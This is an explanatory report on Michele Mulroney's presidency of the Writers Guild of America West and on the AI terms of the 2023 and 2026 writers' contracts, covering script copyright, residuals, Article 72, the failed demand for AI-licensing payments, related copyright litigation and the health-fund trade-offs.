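# Michele Mulroney's WGA West Presidency and AI in the 2026 Writers' Contract

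## What AI protections did writers already have before the 2026 talks?

Michele Mulroney, co-writer of the film *Sherlock Holmes: A Game of Shadows*, became president of the Writers Guild of America West (WGAW) in 2025 after four years as vice president, according to the union's profile page (WGAW, *Michele Mulroney*). Hollywood's writers were due to negotiate a new contract with the studios the following spring. They were most concerned about their health fund, which rising medical costs had strained, but they also wanted stronger terms on artificial intelligence (AI), chiefly a rule that studios pay them when they license scripts to train AI systems. In April 2026, members ratified a four-year contract with 90.38 per cent in favour (WGA, 2026). It requires studios to tell the union about some of those licences and to discuss them on request, but gives writers no right to payment.

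WGAW and the Writers Guild of America East (WGAE) bargain together as the Guild. Brookings' *Hollywood writers went on strike to protect their livelihoods from generative AI* (2024) estimates that they represent about 11,500 film and television writers. They negotiate with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which bargains for more than 350 producers, including Amazon, Apple, Disney and Netflix. Every few years the two sides renegotiate the Minimum Basic Agreement (MBA), the contract that sets minimum pay and working terms for writers. No company bound by the MBA may pay less than the minimums, though established writers often earn well above them.

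### Who owns a script

A studio that hires a writer usually owns the copyright in the script. Screenwriter John August told the Federal Trade Commission on the Guild's behalf that scripts are "works made for hire", a category in American law in which the employer holds the copyright from the start (*Speaking to the FTC about generative AI*, 2023). A writer therefore generally cannot license the script to an AI developer, or sue one for copying it without permission, because those decisions belong to the studio. Writers rely instead on the union's contract, which August said the union had used over decades to win rights in the work, including the right to payment for reuse.

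A residual is a further payment that a writer receives when a studio or streaming service reuses a produced film or episode. Some residuals are fixed amounts. For a half-hour episode made for one of the largest streaming services, the 2023 contract set a base of $16,724. The foreign residual for the first year was 45 per cent of that base, multiplied by 90 per cent for a service with more than 75 million foreign subscribers, which comes to $6,773. Domestic and foreign residuals over three years totalled $48,165, according to WGAE's *2023 MBA Contract Changes FAQ* (2023). Other residuals are a share of income. On free streaming services that carry advertising, for example, writers of high-budget dramas get 2 per cent of the licence fee after the first 26 weeks.

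Both formulas depend on a finished programme being shown. A studio can also earn money from the same writing by selling an AI developer the right to train on scripts, and a writer who does not own the copyright can share in that money only through a contract.

### The 2023 strike

OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, a few months before the existing MBA expired. Writers told Brookings they feared that studios would generate first drafts with AI and hire people only to polish them. In film, a rewrite paid just over a quarter of the top minimum for an original screenplay. Another fear was that a studio with a long-running, formulaic series could train a system on its back catalogue and have it draft the next episode.

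The Guild initially demanded that AI not write or rewrite covered material or serve as source material, and that nobody train AI on scripts written under the MBA. The studios rejected the proposal and offered annual meetings about advances in technology, according to a WGA list of demands and responses. The strike lasted 148 days and ended in a contract that ran from 25 September 2023 to 1 May 2026. *What's really inside the Hollywood writers' deal*, in the Los Angeles Times, goes through the contract's text line by line. The studios had moved a long way on writing, pay and credit but had conceded almost nothing on training.

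### What Article 72 provides

The AI terms make up Article 72 of the MBA. WGAE's *2026 MBA Contract Changes FAQ* (2026) confirms that the 2026 contract preserves all of them. The signed memorandum of agreement (WGA, 2023) defines generative AI as AI that learns patterns from data and produces content, including written material. It classes the tools behind computer-generated imagery and visual effects as "traditional AI". The companies agree that neither kind is a person, so neither can be a writer, and nothing either produces is "literary material", the MBA's term for the stories, treatments, scripts and similar work it covers.

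That wording matters because credits go to writers, and residuals largely depend on credits. If software cannot be a writer, as August told the commission, it cannot compete with a human for the credit or the money that comes with it.

Paragraph C covers the case writers feared most, in which a company gives a writer AI-generated text and tells them to base a script on it. Ordinarily, a writer who works from material the company has assigned earns a lower minimum than one who writes an original script. A writer who bases a script on source material, such as a novel, also receives a lesser credit. And a writer who did not originate the story may lose "separated rights", such as payments for sequels, which the MBA gives the creator of original material even though the studio holds the copyright. Under paragraph C, AI text does not count as assigned material when the company works out pay or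 as source material when the Guild and the company settle credit, and it cannot disqualify the writer from separated rights. In LAist's *Writers say AI terms in WGA deal set guardrails for the industry*, Guild board member John Rogers explained that AI output does not stand on its own, so a studio cannot treat it like a book to adapt.

In October 2023, Reynolds pointed out a gap in the protection in *Hollywood Unions Take Different Approaches to AI Protections*: it covers only AI text that has not been previously published or exploited. A studio could in principle publish an AI-written story and then commission a script based on it. The companies promised not to publish AI material "for the purposes of evading this provision", but the Guild would have to prove that purpose, and the rule still doesn't cover AI text published for an unrelated reason.

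### A worked example

Suppose that in early 2026 a studio generates a complete screenplay with a chatbot, gives it to a writer with no other material, and offers the minimum fee for a rewrite. The 2023 memorandum includes almost exactly this case as an illustration. The studio owes the full minimum for a screenplay, plus a supplement that applies when the company has assigned no material. With the rates in AMPTP's *2026 WGA Basic Agreement Wage Rate Tables* (2026), the sums are these:

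| Minimum, May 2025 to May 2026 | Film budget of $5 million or more | Lower budget |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite fee offered | $45,470 | $29,826 |
| Screenplay, without treatment | $102,288 | $49,702 |
| Supplement for no assigned material | $22,736 | $11,371 |
| Total the studio owes | $125,024 | $61,073 |

On the bigger film, the writer gets $79,554 more than the studio offered. The total matches, to within a dollar, the $125,023 that WGA's *Schedule of Minimums* lists for an original screenplay, so the writer earns what they would have earned without an AI draft. If the studio then hires a second writer to revise the script, it can pay that writer the ordinary rewrite fee, because the draft is now a human writer's work. The first writer's script also counts in deciding credit.

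The 2026 contract raised these rates by 1.5 per cent for its first year and added a separate minimum of $57,500 for a page-one rewrite of a high-budget screenplay, which is still less than half of what the studio would owe under paragraph C.

So using an AI draft doesn't save the studio any money on the first writer's minimum. But Article 72 does not forbid the studio from generating the draft, and it contains no general ban on machine-written scripts. A staffing rule in the same 2023 contract gives television writers some further protection. According to WGAE, once a company orders a season, it must employ at least three writers, or at least six for thirteen or more episodes, unless a single writer will write every episode.

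### Consent, disclosure and meetings

Paragraph E covers writers' own use of AI. A company may not require a writer, as a condition of employment, to use a program that generates what would otherwise be literary material. It may require tools that do not generate written material, such as plagiarism checkers. A writer who wants to use generative AI needs the company's consent and must follow its policies. The company can refuse, for instance because AI text might weaken its copyright in the script. If it agrees, the writer's work still counts as literary material and earns the corresponding pay and credit. Rogers told LAist that every writer he knew loathed the technology, but the Guild wanted to leave room for future uses such as research.

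The duty to disclose is narrower in the signed memorandum than in the Guild's accounts of it. WGA's *Writers and Artificial Intelligence*, a handbook for members, says employers must disclose any AI-generated material they provide, including AI-generated notes on a script. In the memorandum, the duty applies when a company gives a writer unpublished AI text with instructions to use it as the basis for a script. An executive's AI-written notes on a finished draft do not obviously fit that description. The Guild may well read the clause more broadly than a studio would, but the memorandum prevails where a summary disagrees with it.

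If the Guild asks, each company must meet with it at least twice a year to discuss how the company uses and intends to use generative AI in developing and producing films and programmes. Confidentiality agreements can cover what the company reveals. The Guild keeps its separate right under federal labour law to seek information it needs to enforce the article.

### What 2023 left open

Article 72 did not stop a studio from training an AI system on scripts it owned, or from selling others permission to do so. The Guild had asked for a ban. Instead, in paragraph F, both sides acknowledge that the law on generative AI is uncertain, and each reserves all its rights on anything the article does not expressly address.

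Paragraph F then gives the example of a writer who has kept "reserved rights" under Article 16.B, the part of the MBA that leaves television writers certain rights in their original material. That writer, or the Guild on the writer's behalf, may still argue that training on the material falls within those rights. WGAW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a broader claim, in which the Guild reserves the right to assert that the MBA or other law prohibits training on writers' material generally. The opening words of paragraph F are wide enough to allow that argument, but the only argument the paragraph spells out is for writers with reserved rights, which many writers don't have. The studios reserved their rights too, so the paragraph did not settle who would win. To collect any money on these claims, the Guild would have had to persuade an arbitrator or a court.

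The 2023 terms also did not put payment for AI training on the agenda of the twice-yearly meetings. The Directors Guild, which had reached its own deal with the AMPTP three months earlier, had at least secured talks about what payment, if any, might be appropriate for such training, as Reynolds notes. It had no guarantee of payment either.

The MBA binds film and television companies, but August told the commission that most of the real work in AI was going on at firms such as Google, Facebook and OpenAI, with which the Guild had no contract. If one of those firms copied scripts without asking, Article 72 gave writers no claim against it, and different wording could not have changed that.

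### How the terms worked in practice

In 2025, Written By, the Guild's magazine, reported that the Guild had met individually with every major studio, as the 2023 contract allowed, and had so far seen no evidence that the studios were using AI to generate written material or assigning writers to work with such material.

This is the Guild's own account, and it is incomplete because it relied on what studios chose to reveal in meetings and what members reported. A studio that experimented with AI drafts but never gave one to a writer would have had nothing to disclose under paragraph C. Still, with bargaining a year or less away, the Guild had good reason to publicise any breach it found, which makes the report somewhat more credible.

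Companies had begun asking to run AI transcription during pitch meetings on Zoom, a problem the 2023 negotiators had not written a clause for. The Guild told writers to refuse because it considered a transcript of a pitch to be free written material. It also kept teaching members the existing rules, with an online session about Article 72 on 3 December 2025 that it advertised as WGAW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

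No later public statement updates the 2025 finding. On its AI page, revised on 13 November 2026, WGAW promises strong enforcement and asks members to report any encounter with AI at work. The page lists court filings, consultation responses and bills the union has endorsed, but no grievance under Article 72. This is weak evidence that there have been no such grievances, since the list covers policy work and a dispute between a writer and a studio could begin and end without appearing there.

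## What has Mulroney said about AI, and what has the Guild done outside the contract?

Mulroney grew up in Britain, the daughter of a factory worker and a janitor, and studied at a London drama school. In her twenties she read scripts for a British film and television studio and began to think she could write one herself. Her first writing job was on *Wishbone*, an American children's series, according to Lee's *The Writers Guild helped bring Kimmel back*, a Los Angeles Times interview from autumn 2025. She writes with her husband, Kieran. She joined WGAW in 2004 and served four terms on its board. TheWrap's *WGA West Names Officers, Board Members After 2025 Elections* (2025) describes her as a key negotiator in the 2023 strike.

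Mulroney ran unopposed for president in September 2025. She received 2,241 votes from 2,567 valid ballots, or 87 per cent, according to WGA West's *Writers Guild of America West Announces 2025 Officers and Board of Directors* (2025). Participation had fallen by more than 32 per cent since the 2023 election, according to Particle's *Michele Mulroney Elected WGA West President in Low-Turnout Vote*. Because she had no opponent and turnout was low, the result is weak evidence of what members thought of her plans for AI.

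### Her position on AI

AI was not at the top of Mulroney's agenda. She told Lee that she wanted to build on the union's earlier gains in AI and other areas, and to persuade the studios to pay more towards the health plan. Particle lists her priorities as the health plan and "free work", meaning writing that companies expect writers to do unpaid.

Mulroney's most direct statement on AI was about copyright. She accused AI companies of "stealing our members' work to build their models" and said she was glad that some studios had begun to sue them. Lee reports that she also expected writers to be "dealing with AI and wrangling that for the rest of our lives".

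She had sounded more accommodating as vice president. In the third week of the 2023 strike, she told KCRW that the Guild was not telling studios to keep AI out of their process. It wanted to protect its members and make sure that AI "doesn't replace writers in fundamental ways" (*WGA is prepared for ‘deep strike’ if necessary, says guild VP*, 2023). The two statements are compatible, because in 2023 she was talking about how studios use AI on a production, and in 2025 she was objecting to developers who copy scripts without permission.

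Her own record on AI is thin, though. She did not say in either interview what a fair payment for training would be, or whether a writer should be able to refuse it. In a December 2025 interview about Netflix's $82.7 billion bid for Warner Bros.' studio and streaming business, she feared that a merged company would sell more programmes to itself at low prices, which would cut residuals. The written account, The Ankler's *WGA Prez’ Dire Warning on Netflix-WB*, does not mention AI.

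Her colleagues have made the case in more detail. John Rogers, who co-chairs WGAW's AI advisory committee, connected AI training with the union's long effort to win writers a share in the value of their work. "We refuse to allow AI to steal our work," he told Written By. Soon after the 2023 strike, John August explained why the Guild could not rely on bargaining alone, saying that the contract had brought real protections but that writers needed "public policy solutions too".

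### Pressing the studios to sue

Neither the MBA nor copyright gave most writers a claim against AI developers, so the Guild first tried to get the studios to sue.

In November 2024, The Atlantic reported that AI companies had trained systems on OpenSubtitles, a data set of film and television subtitles. The data set covered every best picture Oscar winner from 1950 to 2016 and thousands of television episodes, including some from *The Sopranos* and *The Simpsons*. Subtitles reproduce most of the dialogue, though they are not scripts. TheWrap's *WGA Calls on Studios to Take ‘Immediate Legal Action’ on AI Companies* lists Apple, Salesforce and Nvidia as having used the data, and the Los Angeles Times' *Writers Guild demands studios stop tech companies from training AI* (2024) adds Meta and Anthropic.

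On 11 December 2024, the WGAW board and the WGAE council wrote to the heads of Amazon MGM Studios, Disney, NBCUniversal, Netflix, Paramount Global, Sony and Warner Bros. Discovery. The guilds accused the studios of doing "nothing to stop this theft" and urged them to take immediate legal action against any company that had trained AI on members' work. They also complained that technology companies now wanted to sell the studios expensive services built on that work.

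Under Article 50 of the MBA, studios hold "in trust" the rights that the contract reserves to certain writers of original material. In the letter, the Guild argued that these include the right to use a work for AI training, and that a studio therefore has a trustee's duty to protect that right.

This argument covers only writers with separated rights, while the Guild demanded that studios sue over all members' work. It also depends on training falling within the reserved rights, a question the 2023 contract left open. The studios did not answer the argument in public, and the Los Angeles Times reported that their representatives declined to comment or did not respond.

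In 2025, Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery were among the studios that sued AI companies for copyright infringement. Mulroney welcomed the lawsuits, using the 2024 letter's wording to say that some studios had "come off the sidelines". The letter did not necessarily persuade them to sue, since studios have their own reasons to protect valuable characters and films.

On 11 December 2025, a year to the day after the Guild's letter, Disney announced a significant investment in OpenAI and a three-year licence that let OpenAI's video generator, Sora, use hundreds of Disney characters. The Guild's leaders wrote to members that day, in WGA East's *WGA on Disney-Sora Licensing Deal* (2025). They acknowledged that Disney had sent Google a demand to stop infringing its copyright, but said the OpenAI deal "appears to sanction its theft of our work". They promised to question Disney about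 how far users' videos would draw on members' writing.

Mulroney was one of 43 people who signed the letter, so it is better evidence of the Guild's position than of hers. The deal also exposed a weakness in asking studios to sue, because a studio that successfully asserts its copyright can more easily charge for a licence and keep the fee.

### The Ross case

The AI companies' main defence is fair use, the rule in American copyright law that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Courts weigh four factors. The two that matter most in the AI cases are whether the copier used the work for a new purpose, which lawyers call a "transformative" use, and whether the copying harms the market for the original.

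*Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* was an early test. Ross, a start-up, wanted to build a search engine that answered plain-language legal questions with passages from court judgments. A contractor wrote about 25,000 training memos for it, each with a legal question and four to six passages graded by relevance. Many of the questions were based on headnotes, short summaries of points of law that Thomson Reuters' editors write for its Westlaw database. A federal judge in Delaware ruled that Ross had infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes and rejected its fair use defense.

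Ross appealed, arguing that the headnotes did not deserve copyright protection and that its use of them was "spectacularly transformative", according to Bloomberg Law's *Ross Urges 3rd Cir. to Reverse First AI Training Fair Use Ruling* (2025). On 26 November 2025, two months into Mulroney's presidency, WGAW joined WGAE, the performers' union SAG-AFTRA and others in an amicus brief supporting Thomson Reuters. An amicus brief is a written argument from someone who is not a party to the case, and the judges are free to ignore it.

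The Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit ruled against Ross on 29 September 2026. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* calls it the first American appellate decision on whether AI training can be fair use. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), writing for the court, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". The court found that the headnotes had a creative spark and that Ross had used them for a very similar purpose to compete directly with Westlaw.

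WGAW summarises the Delaware decision as a ruling that training on copyrighted material without consent is not fair use. The courts' decisions were narrower. Ross advertised its product against Westlaw, and some law firms switched from one to the other. Its system returned passages from existing judgments rather than generating new text. A screenplay would easily pass the creativity test that Ross said the headnotes failed. But it is much harder to show that a general-purpose chatbot competes with a particular screenplay as Ross did with Westlaw.

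The decision may not be final either. Ross has asked the full Third Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the three judges "asked the wrong question" at every step, according to Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*. The Third Circuit's rulings also do not bind the federal court in New York hearing the largest case about generative AI.

### The case against OpenAI and Microsoft

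The Authors Guild, which represents book authors and is separate from the WGA, sued OpenAI in September 2023. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft that December. Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan is now handling these and similar suits together. In September 2026 the parties asked him to rule on fair use without a trial, and on 6 November he accepted 56 amicus briefs (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*).

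WGAW joined two of the briefs. In the first, which WGAW dates to 29 October, it sided with the publishers alongside WGAE, SAG-AFTRA and the American Federation of Musicians. *Entertainment Unions Step Into OpenAI Copyright Infringement Case* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the unions accused OpenAI of "appropriating the work of middle- and working-class people" and argued that unlicensed training harms the professionals behind a work as well as the company that owns it. The unions said they were defending more than 250,000 workers. In the second brief, a day later, WGAW and WGAE joined the AI Coalition for Data Integrity and others to argue that the outcome would have serious consequences for other copyright owners.

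OpenAI and Microsoft reply that their models learn from works and do not reproduce them. Law professor Matthew Sag makes a similar argument in detail. Hendrix lists him among those who supported neither side, but most of his points favour the developers. In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026), he argues that training is highly transformative and that a court should judge it by what a model produces under realistic conditions. On this view, a model that has processed a thousand thrillers does not replace any of them if it does not reproduce them.

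Sag also disputes that developers have deprived anyone of licence fees. He argues that if training is transformative, copyright owners had no right to control that market and so were not owed the fees. He thinks licensing at the scale of the internet is impossible. He is also sceptical of the claim that a flood of machine-made work will dilute the market, because that harm is collective and speculative, while copyright protects individual works. That objection matters for the Guild's argument, much of which is about harm to a profession. Sag accepts that indirect competition from a model's output could count as harm in some circumstances, and that it may matter whether a developer obtained its copies lawfully.

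The US government has sided with the developers on training. It urged the court to consider training separately from what a model later shows the public, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *US Government Backs Fair Use for AI Training in OpenAI Copyright Litigation*. Fischer (2026) notes in *Hollywood backs NYT in AI copyright battle versus OpenAI, Microsoft* that this support does not necessarily extend to a model's outputs.

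The argument that licensing is impractical is weaker for Hollywood than for the web as a whole, because a few studios own large libraries and a developer could get a lot of material from a handful of agreements. The talent agency CAA and the Human Consent Foundation, joined by the actor Cate Blanchett and the director Steven Soderbergh, argued in a brief that training licences are workable. Disney's deal shows that a studio and a developer can agree terms, at least for characters. Sag responds that companies may sign such deals to gain access to material or avoid a lawsuit, so the deals do not prove that a wider market exists.

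*Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (Authors Guild, 2026) reports that the parties had finished their written arguments by 24 November 2026 and that the court had not yet set a hearing. The losing side can appeal. If the developers win, they will have less reason to pay studios for scripts they can obtain elsewhere. If the publishers win, copyright owners will be able to charge for the use of their work in training or refuse to allow it, though most screenwriters would still need a contract to get a share of the money.

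### Disclosure rules

The Guild has backed several bills that would make developers disclose their training material, because a copyright owner can sue or ask for a fee only after finding out that a developer has used the work. Writers learned about OpenSubtitles from a magazine, not from the companies that trained on it.

California's Assembly Bill 412, which Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced in February 2025, would require developers of generative AI to tell copyright owners how they used the owners' material in training. It would not require developers to ask permission or pay. Because studios own the copyright to most scripts, the information would usually go to the studio, and a writer would depend on the studio to pass it on or act on it.

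WGAW sent a letter supporting AB 412 and still described it as a bill in November 2026. The legislative session in which Bauer-Kahan introduced it ended that August. If lawmakers did not pass it by then, its supporters will need a new bill.

Both unions endorsed the federal Generative AI Copyright Disclosure Act, which Adam Schiff, then a U.S. representative, introduced in April 2024. The bill would make developers disclose every copyrighted work they use to build or alter a training data set.

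WGAE has also endorsed Senator Peter Welch's TRAIN Act, which would let a rights holder subpoena a developer's training records if they believed in good faith that the developer had copied their work into a model. If the developer did not comply, a court would presume that it had copied the work unless the developer proved otherwise. WGAE says that writers with separated rights could use this procedure, which would let some screenwriters find out whether their work had been copied without waiting for a studio to act.

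WGAW has also taken part in consultations in Europe. In September 2024 it contributed to one on general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act, and in November 2026 it responded to one on copyright and generative AI. Its public list of AI actions includes the second response but does not describe its argument. A consultation gathers opinions before officials decide whether to propose anything, so that response has not changed any rule that applies to writers.

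## What did the Guild ask for on AI in 2026, and why did it settle without payment?

Before it bargains with the studios, the Guild must ask its members to approve a Pattern of Demands, a list of general objectives. In 2026 the Guild sought larger contributions to the health and pension funds, higher minimums, better streaming residuals and stronger protection against free work. On AI, it sought only to "expand the MBA's AI protections" (TheWrap, *WGA Members Approve Bargaining Agenda*). Members approved the list ten days before talks began in March, with 97.4 per cent in favour (Particle.news, *WGA Members Approve Bargaining Demands*).

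The Guild told members that its pattern of demands did not detail the proposals it would make, and it does not appear to have published them. In 2023, it had released a list of its demands and the studios' answers. The best evidence of what it asked for in 2026 is what its negotiators told reporters. They wanted payment when studios license writers' work for AI, but they did not publicly name a rate or formula. TheWrap's *The WGA-AMPTP Deal Reflects a Major Shift in Hollywood’s Labor Talks*, the fullest account of the negotiations, calls licensing the Guild's "one big concern" on AI. The union had decided that its 2023 protections needed few changes.

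### August's case for payment

John August, who co-chaired the negotiating committee with Danielle Sanchez-Witzel, argued for payment in an interview with The Hollywood Reporter, which The A.V. Club's *The WGA wants residuals for writers whose work is fed into AI* quotes. August accepted that the studios own the copyright, but said the MBA gives writers a share when their employers make money by creating new things from their films and programmes. He argued that a studio that licenses those works to an AI developer is doing the same, so it should pay the writers too.

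August said the 2023 protections had held up and that the studios were "not ingesting our scripts to generate materials to replace us". The new demand was milder than the ban the Guild had sought in 2023, because a studio could still license its scripts as long as it paid the writers.

August wanted payment for "training and AI outputs based on our work". Under that wording, the studio would owe writers if a developer trained a system on their scripts. It would also owe a writer if the developer let users generate videos of a character the writer helped create, even if the system wasn't trained on any script.

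The comparison with residuals is persuasive as a principle but harder to turn into a formula. Residuals are paid on a particular film or episode with known writers, while a training licence might cover an entire library, and nobody can easily measure how much one script contributed to a model's output. The two sides could have avoided that problem by agreeing on a flat fee per script or a percentage of the licence fee to be divided among the writers. August acknowledged in TheWrap's *WGA’s Crunched Health Plan Takes Center Stage* that the Guild still had to work out the right payment structure.

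### The Disney deal

The Guild's main example was Disney's December 2025 agreement to license its characters for OpenAI's Sora. August said the deal made clear that the companies "intend to monetize this IP for use with AI", according to Davies's Los Angeles Times report from just before the talks, *'They're willing to fight.' WGA leaders brace for tough negotiations*.

Disney (2025) said it would invest $1 billion in OpenAI, receive warrants to buy more shares, become a major customer and stream a selection of Sora users' videos on Disney+. The companies still had to negotiate definitive agreements and get their boards' approval.

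The deal was an awkward precedent for paying writers because it would have produced no cash fee for them to share. The $1 billion was to go from Disney to OpenAI, and Disney was to receive warrants instead of a cash licence fee, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026). Laughing Place's *Disney and OpenAI* reports that Disney also said the agreement prohibited OpenAI from training on its material. A rule that covered only training licences would therefore not have applied to the deal that made the demand urgent, although August's broader wording would have.

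On 24 March 2026, in the second week of the Guild's talks, OpenAI announced that it would discontinue Sora and that its partnership with Disney was ending. City AM's *OpenAI shuts Sora and drops Disney deal in AI reset* reports that OpenAI told the BBC it wanted to focus on robotics and on systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Cost was probably a large part of the decision. Semafor's *OpenAI shuts down Sora gaming app* (2026) cites a Forbes estimate that OpenAI was spending $15 million a day on users' videos, and Campus Technology's *OpenAI Drops Sora Short-Form AI Video Platform* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Sora was taking computing power from other teams.

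Disney and OpenAI had never finalised their agreement and no money had changed hands, according to Cartoon Brew's *OpenAI Shutters GenAI Video Platform Sora, Derailing Its $1B Disney Partnership*. After the deal collapsed, Disney said it would "continue to engage with AI platforms", in a statement quoted in OPB's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026).

### The studios' answer

The AMPTP said little in public about paying writers for AI licences. Before the talks, its spokesperson promised only good-faith bargaining and "balanced solutions". Unnamed AMPTP insiders told TheWrap that the demand would face "significant pushback" (*WGA, AMPTP Make Tentative Agreement Official* (2026), in TheWrap).

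TheWrap's later account says the demand stalled fairly quickly, especially after the Disney deal collapsed. The AMPTP used the collapse to argue that studios had not seriously developed AI licensing as a source of revenue. The reporter interviewed August and Sanchez-Witzel on the record and several other insiders anonymously, but the article does not attribute this part of the story to any of them.

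The studios had made a similar argument in 2023, when they said it was too early to deal with AI and that they would rather wait until 2026, according to Fortune (2023). August expected to hear it again. He told Davies that the Guild would be sceptical of any claim that the industry was too young for more safeguards, because DVDs and the internet had profoundly changed how writers were paid. If the union waits until a new market is established, it has to ask companies to give up income they already consider theirs.

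The studios were right that there was little or no money to share yet, so a payment rule would have cost them little in 2026. They were probably more concerned about the precedent. The collapse of the Disney deal was weak evidence about the future of licensing, since OpenAI closed Sora because of its own costs and priorities. Entertainment lawyer Jonathan Handel gave TheWrap a better reason to expect a delay. He thought studios would avoid another major licensing deal until their lawyers were sure how courts would apply fair use to AI training.

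### Three weeks of talks

In interviews before the talks, Mulroney spoke mostly about the health plan and the Guild's resolve, while August made the Guild's case on AI. She told Davies that members had often shown they were "willing to fight" and that she hoped the studios had learned from 2023. She told TheWrap that the companies were making billions from streaming and that the Guild's requests were "very affordable and addressable".

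Negotiations opened on 16 March at the Los Angeles headquarters of SAG-AFTRA, whose own talks with the studios had just paused after five weeks without a deal. The AMPTP had a new president, Greg Hessinger, a former head of the Screen Actors Guild. Studio insiders told TheWrap that he began with a substantial offer on health contributions, hoping the Guild would consider a longer contract in return. August, in his fifth round of bargaining, said the companies "came ready to talk on day one", whereas in past years whole weeks had passed with nothing accomplished.

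The two sides reached a tentative agreement on 4 April, almost four weeks before the old contract expired, and the Guild's negotiating committee approved it unanimously. A week later, Mulroney and other leaders presented it to members on Zoom and took questions for an hour, mostly about health care, according to The Ankler's *The WGA Deal’s ‘Cruelest Cut’*.

Members voted from 16 to 24 April and ratified the contract by 4,282 votes to 456. The Verge (2023) reported that 8,435 of 8,525 ballots, about 99 per cent, were in favour in 2023. Turnout fell by 44 per cent, while votes against rose from about 90 to 456. Broadcast's *More than 90% of writers’ guild vote in favour of new contract* puts the Guild's membership at more than 11,000, so fewer than half voted in 2026.

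Members had more reason to vote in 2023, after nearly five months on strike, than in 2026. The 2026 result also does not show what they thought of the AI terms, because they could only accept or reject the whole contract.

### The health fund and the fourth year

The Guild's most urgent problem was its health fund. Annual contributions fell from $241.1 million in 2022 to $219.8 million in 2025, as studios made fewer programmes and employed fewer writers. The fund's annual costs rose from $172 million in 2020 to $281.7 million in 2025, when they exceeded contributions by about $62 million. The Guild warned that the fund could run out of reserves within three years.

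Under the new contract, studios pay 16.25 per cent of a writer's covered earnings into the health fund in the first year and 16.75 per cent from the second, up from 13 per cent. They also pay contributions on more of each writer's income. WGA West projects at least $321 million in additional funding over the contract, of which $280 million is new company money. Most of the rest is a $25 million transfer from the paid parental leave fund. When the Guild last sought a large increase for the health fund, in 2017, it won a projected $66 million over three years.

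Writers will also pay more for health coverage. From January 2027, single members on the main plan, who now pay no premium, will pay $75 a month, and the yearly limit on what a member owes for in-network care will rise from $1,000 to $2,500. In July 2027, the minimum earnings to qualify for coverage will rise from $46,759 to $53,773.

In return for the money, the studios wanted a longer contract. They pushed for five years instead of the usual three, according to Broadcast, and settled for four. Before the talks, Sanchez-Witzel had told TheWrap that putting more years between negotiations was "exactly the wrong lesson to take away from 2023". WGAE later said in its guide to the contract that the committee agreed to four years to get the contributions the health fund needed.

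The extra year also matters for AI, because the next scheduled negotiations are not until spring 2030. OpenAI launched Sora, made its deal with Disney and announced Sora's closure all during the 2023 contract, which was more than a year shorter than the new one. August pointed out that the Guild had accepted four-year contracts in the 1960s and 1970s and later returned to three.

### Did the Guild give up AI payment for health money?

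The Guild settled without training payments and won a great deal of money for health care. Snow (2026) writes in *Hollywood's AI war cools off* that the Guild dropped its demand for the payments and fought for health care instead, but cites no source for the idea that it chose one over the other.

The Guild has acknowledged accepting a fourth contract year in exchange for the health money. No named negotiator has publicly described a similar exchange involving AI. The timing also makes it less likely that the Guild directly swapped its AI demand for health money. According to TheWrap, the AI demand stalled early, while the studios agreed to the final figure for health contributions only in the last days, after a concerted push by the Guild. The Guild could still have maintained the AI demand and withdrawn it at the end, but no published account describes this.

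The Guild had enough bargaining power to win gains beyond the health fund. The studios also agreed to a new minimum for page-one rewrites and raised the bonus for the most-watched streaming programmes from 50 to 75 per cent of the residual. Handel was surprised that the studios would negotiate on anything beyond health. Their willingness to spend money elsewhere suggests that they objected to AI payments in particular.

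The most likely explanation is that the Guild didn't think AI payments were worth a strike. Its health fund was running out of money, its members were short of work, and there was no licensing income to divide. This is an inference, but it fits August's description of the contract as "a deal we agreed to secure the future of our health plan".

### The critics' case

The harshest criticism came from the World Socialist Web Site, which urged members to vote no. In *Reject the Writers Guild of America sellout contract!*, Wells (2026) argued that the agreement had "no meaningful AI protections" and that the union had surrendered without a fight. He noted that the Guild had not even held a strike authorisation vote, in which members vote to let their leaders call a strike. Unions often use such a vote to pressure employers before a contract expires.

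Several members told The Ankler that they were seriously considering a no vote. The complaints it reports are mainly about health costs, eligibility and the contract's longer term, and The Ankler says AI "largely got a pass" in the negotiations.

Marc Guggenheim, who created the Arrowverse superhero series, thought no better outcome had been available. He told The Ankler that the union had relied on the threat of a strike for at least 20 years, and "we obviously didn't have that this year". Television writing jobs covered by the union had fallen by 1,319 between 2023 and 2024, according to TheWrap. In June, the World Socialist Web Site's *Why the Hollywood unions actually “didn’t put up a fight” this year* (2026) rejected that explanation, arguing that hard times were a reason to fight and that union leaders had accepted the studios' terms for the industry.

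Wells is right that the Guild did not test how far a strike threat would have moved the studios. But the 2023 strike won almost nothing on training, and the Guild would have threatened a strike in 2026 with fewer members working. The Guild also won far more for the health fund in 2026 than in 2017, when talks continued until less than an hour before the strike deadline. That comparison makes the 2026 deal look somewhat better than it was, because this time the studios got a longer contract and cuts to benefits in return.

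Mulroney defended the contract on the day members ratified it, saying that writers had put the health fund back on a sustainable path and built on the gains of 2023 despite a shrinking industry and "runaway healthcare cost inflation". She did not mention AI, and the WGA announcement did not list the new AI clause among the contract's gains. However, WGAE president Tom Fontana promised to monitor how the industry used the technology. Sanchez-Witzel responded to concerns about the longer term by saying that collective action happens every day, not only when a contract is up for renewal.

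### The staff strike

About 115 WGAW employees went on strike on 17 February over their first union contract and picketed the opening day of the studio talks, according to TheWrap's *Writers Guild Staffers Picket Union’s First Day of Contract Negotiations* (2026). WGAW cancelled its Los Angeles awards ceremony because it did not want to ask guests to cross a picket line. Mulroney said she respected the staff's right to strike. Under WGAW's constitution, executive director Ellen Stutzman manages the staff, and the elected board does not negotiate their contract.

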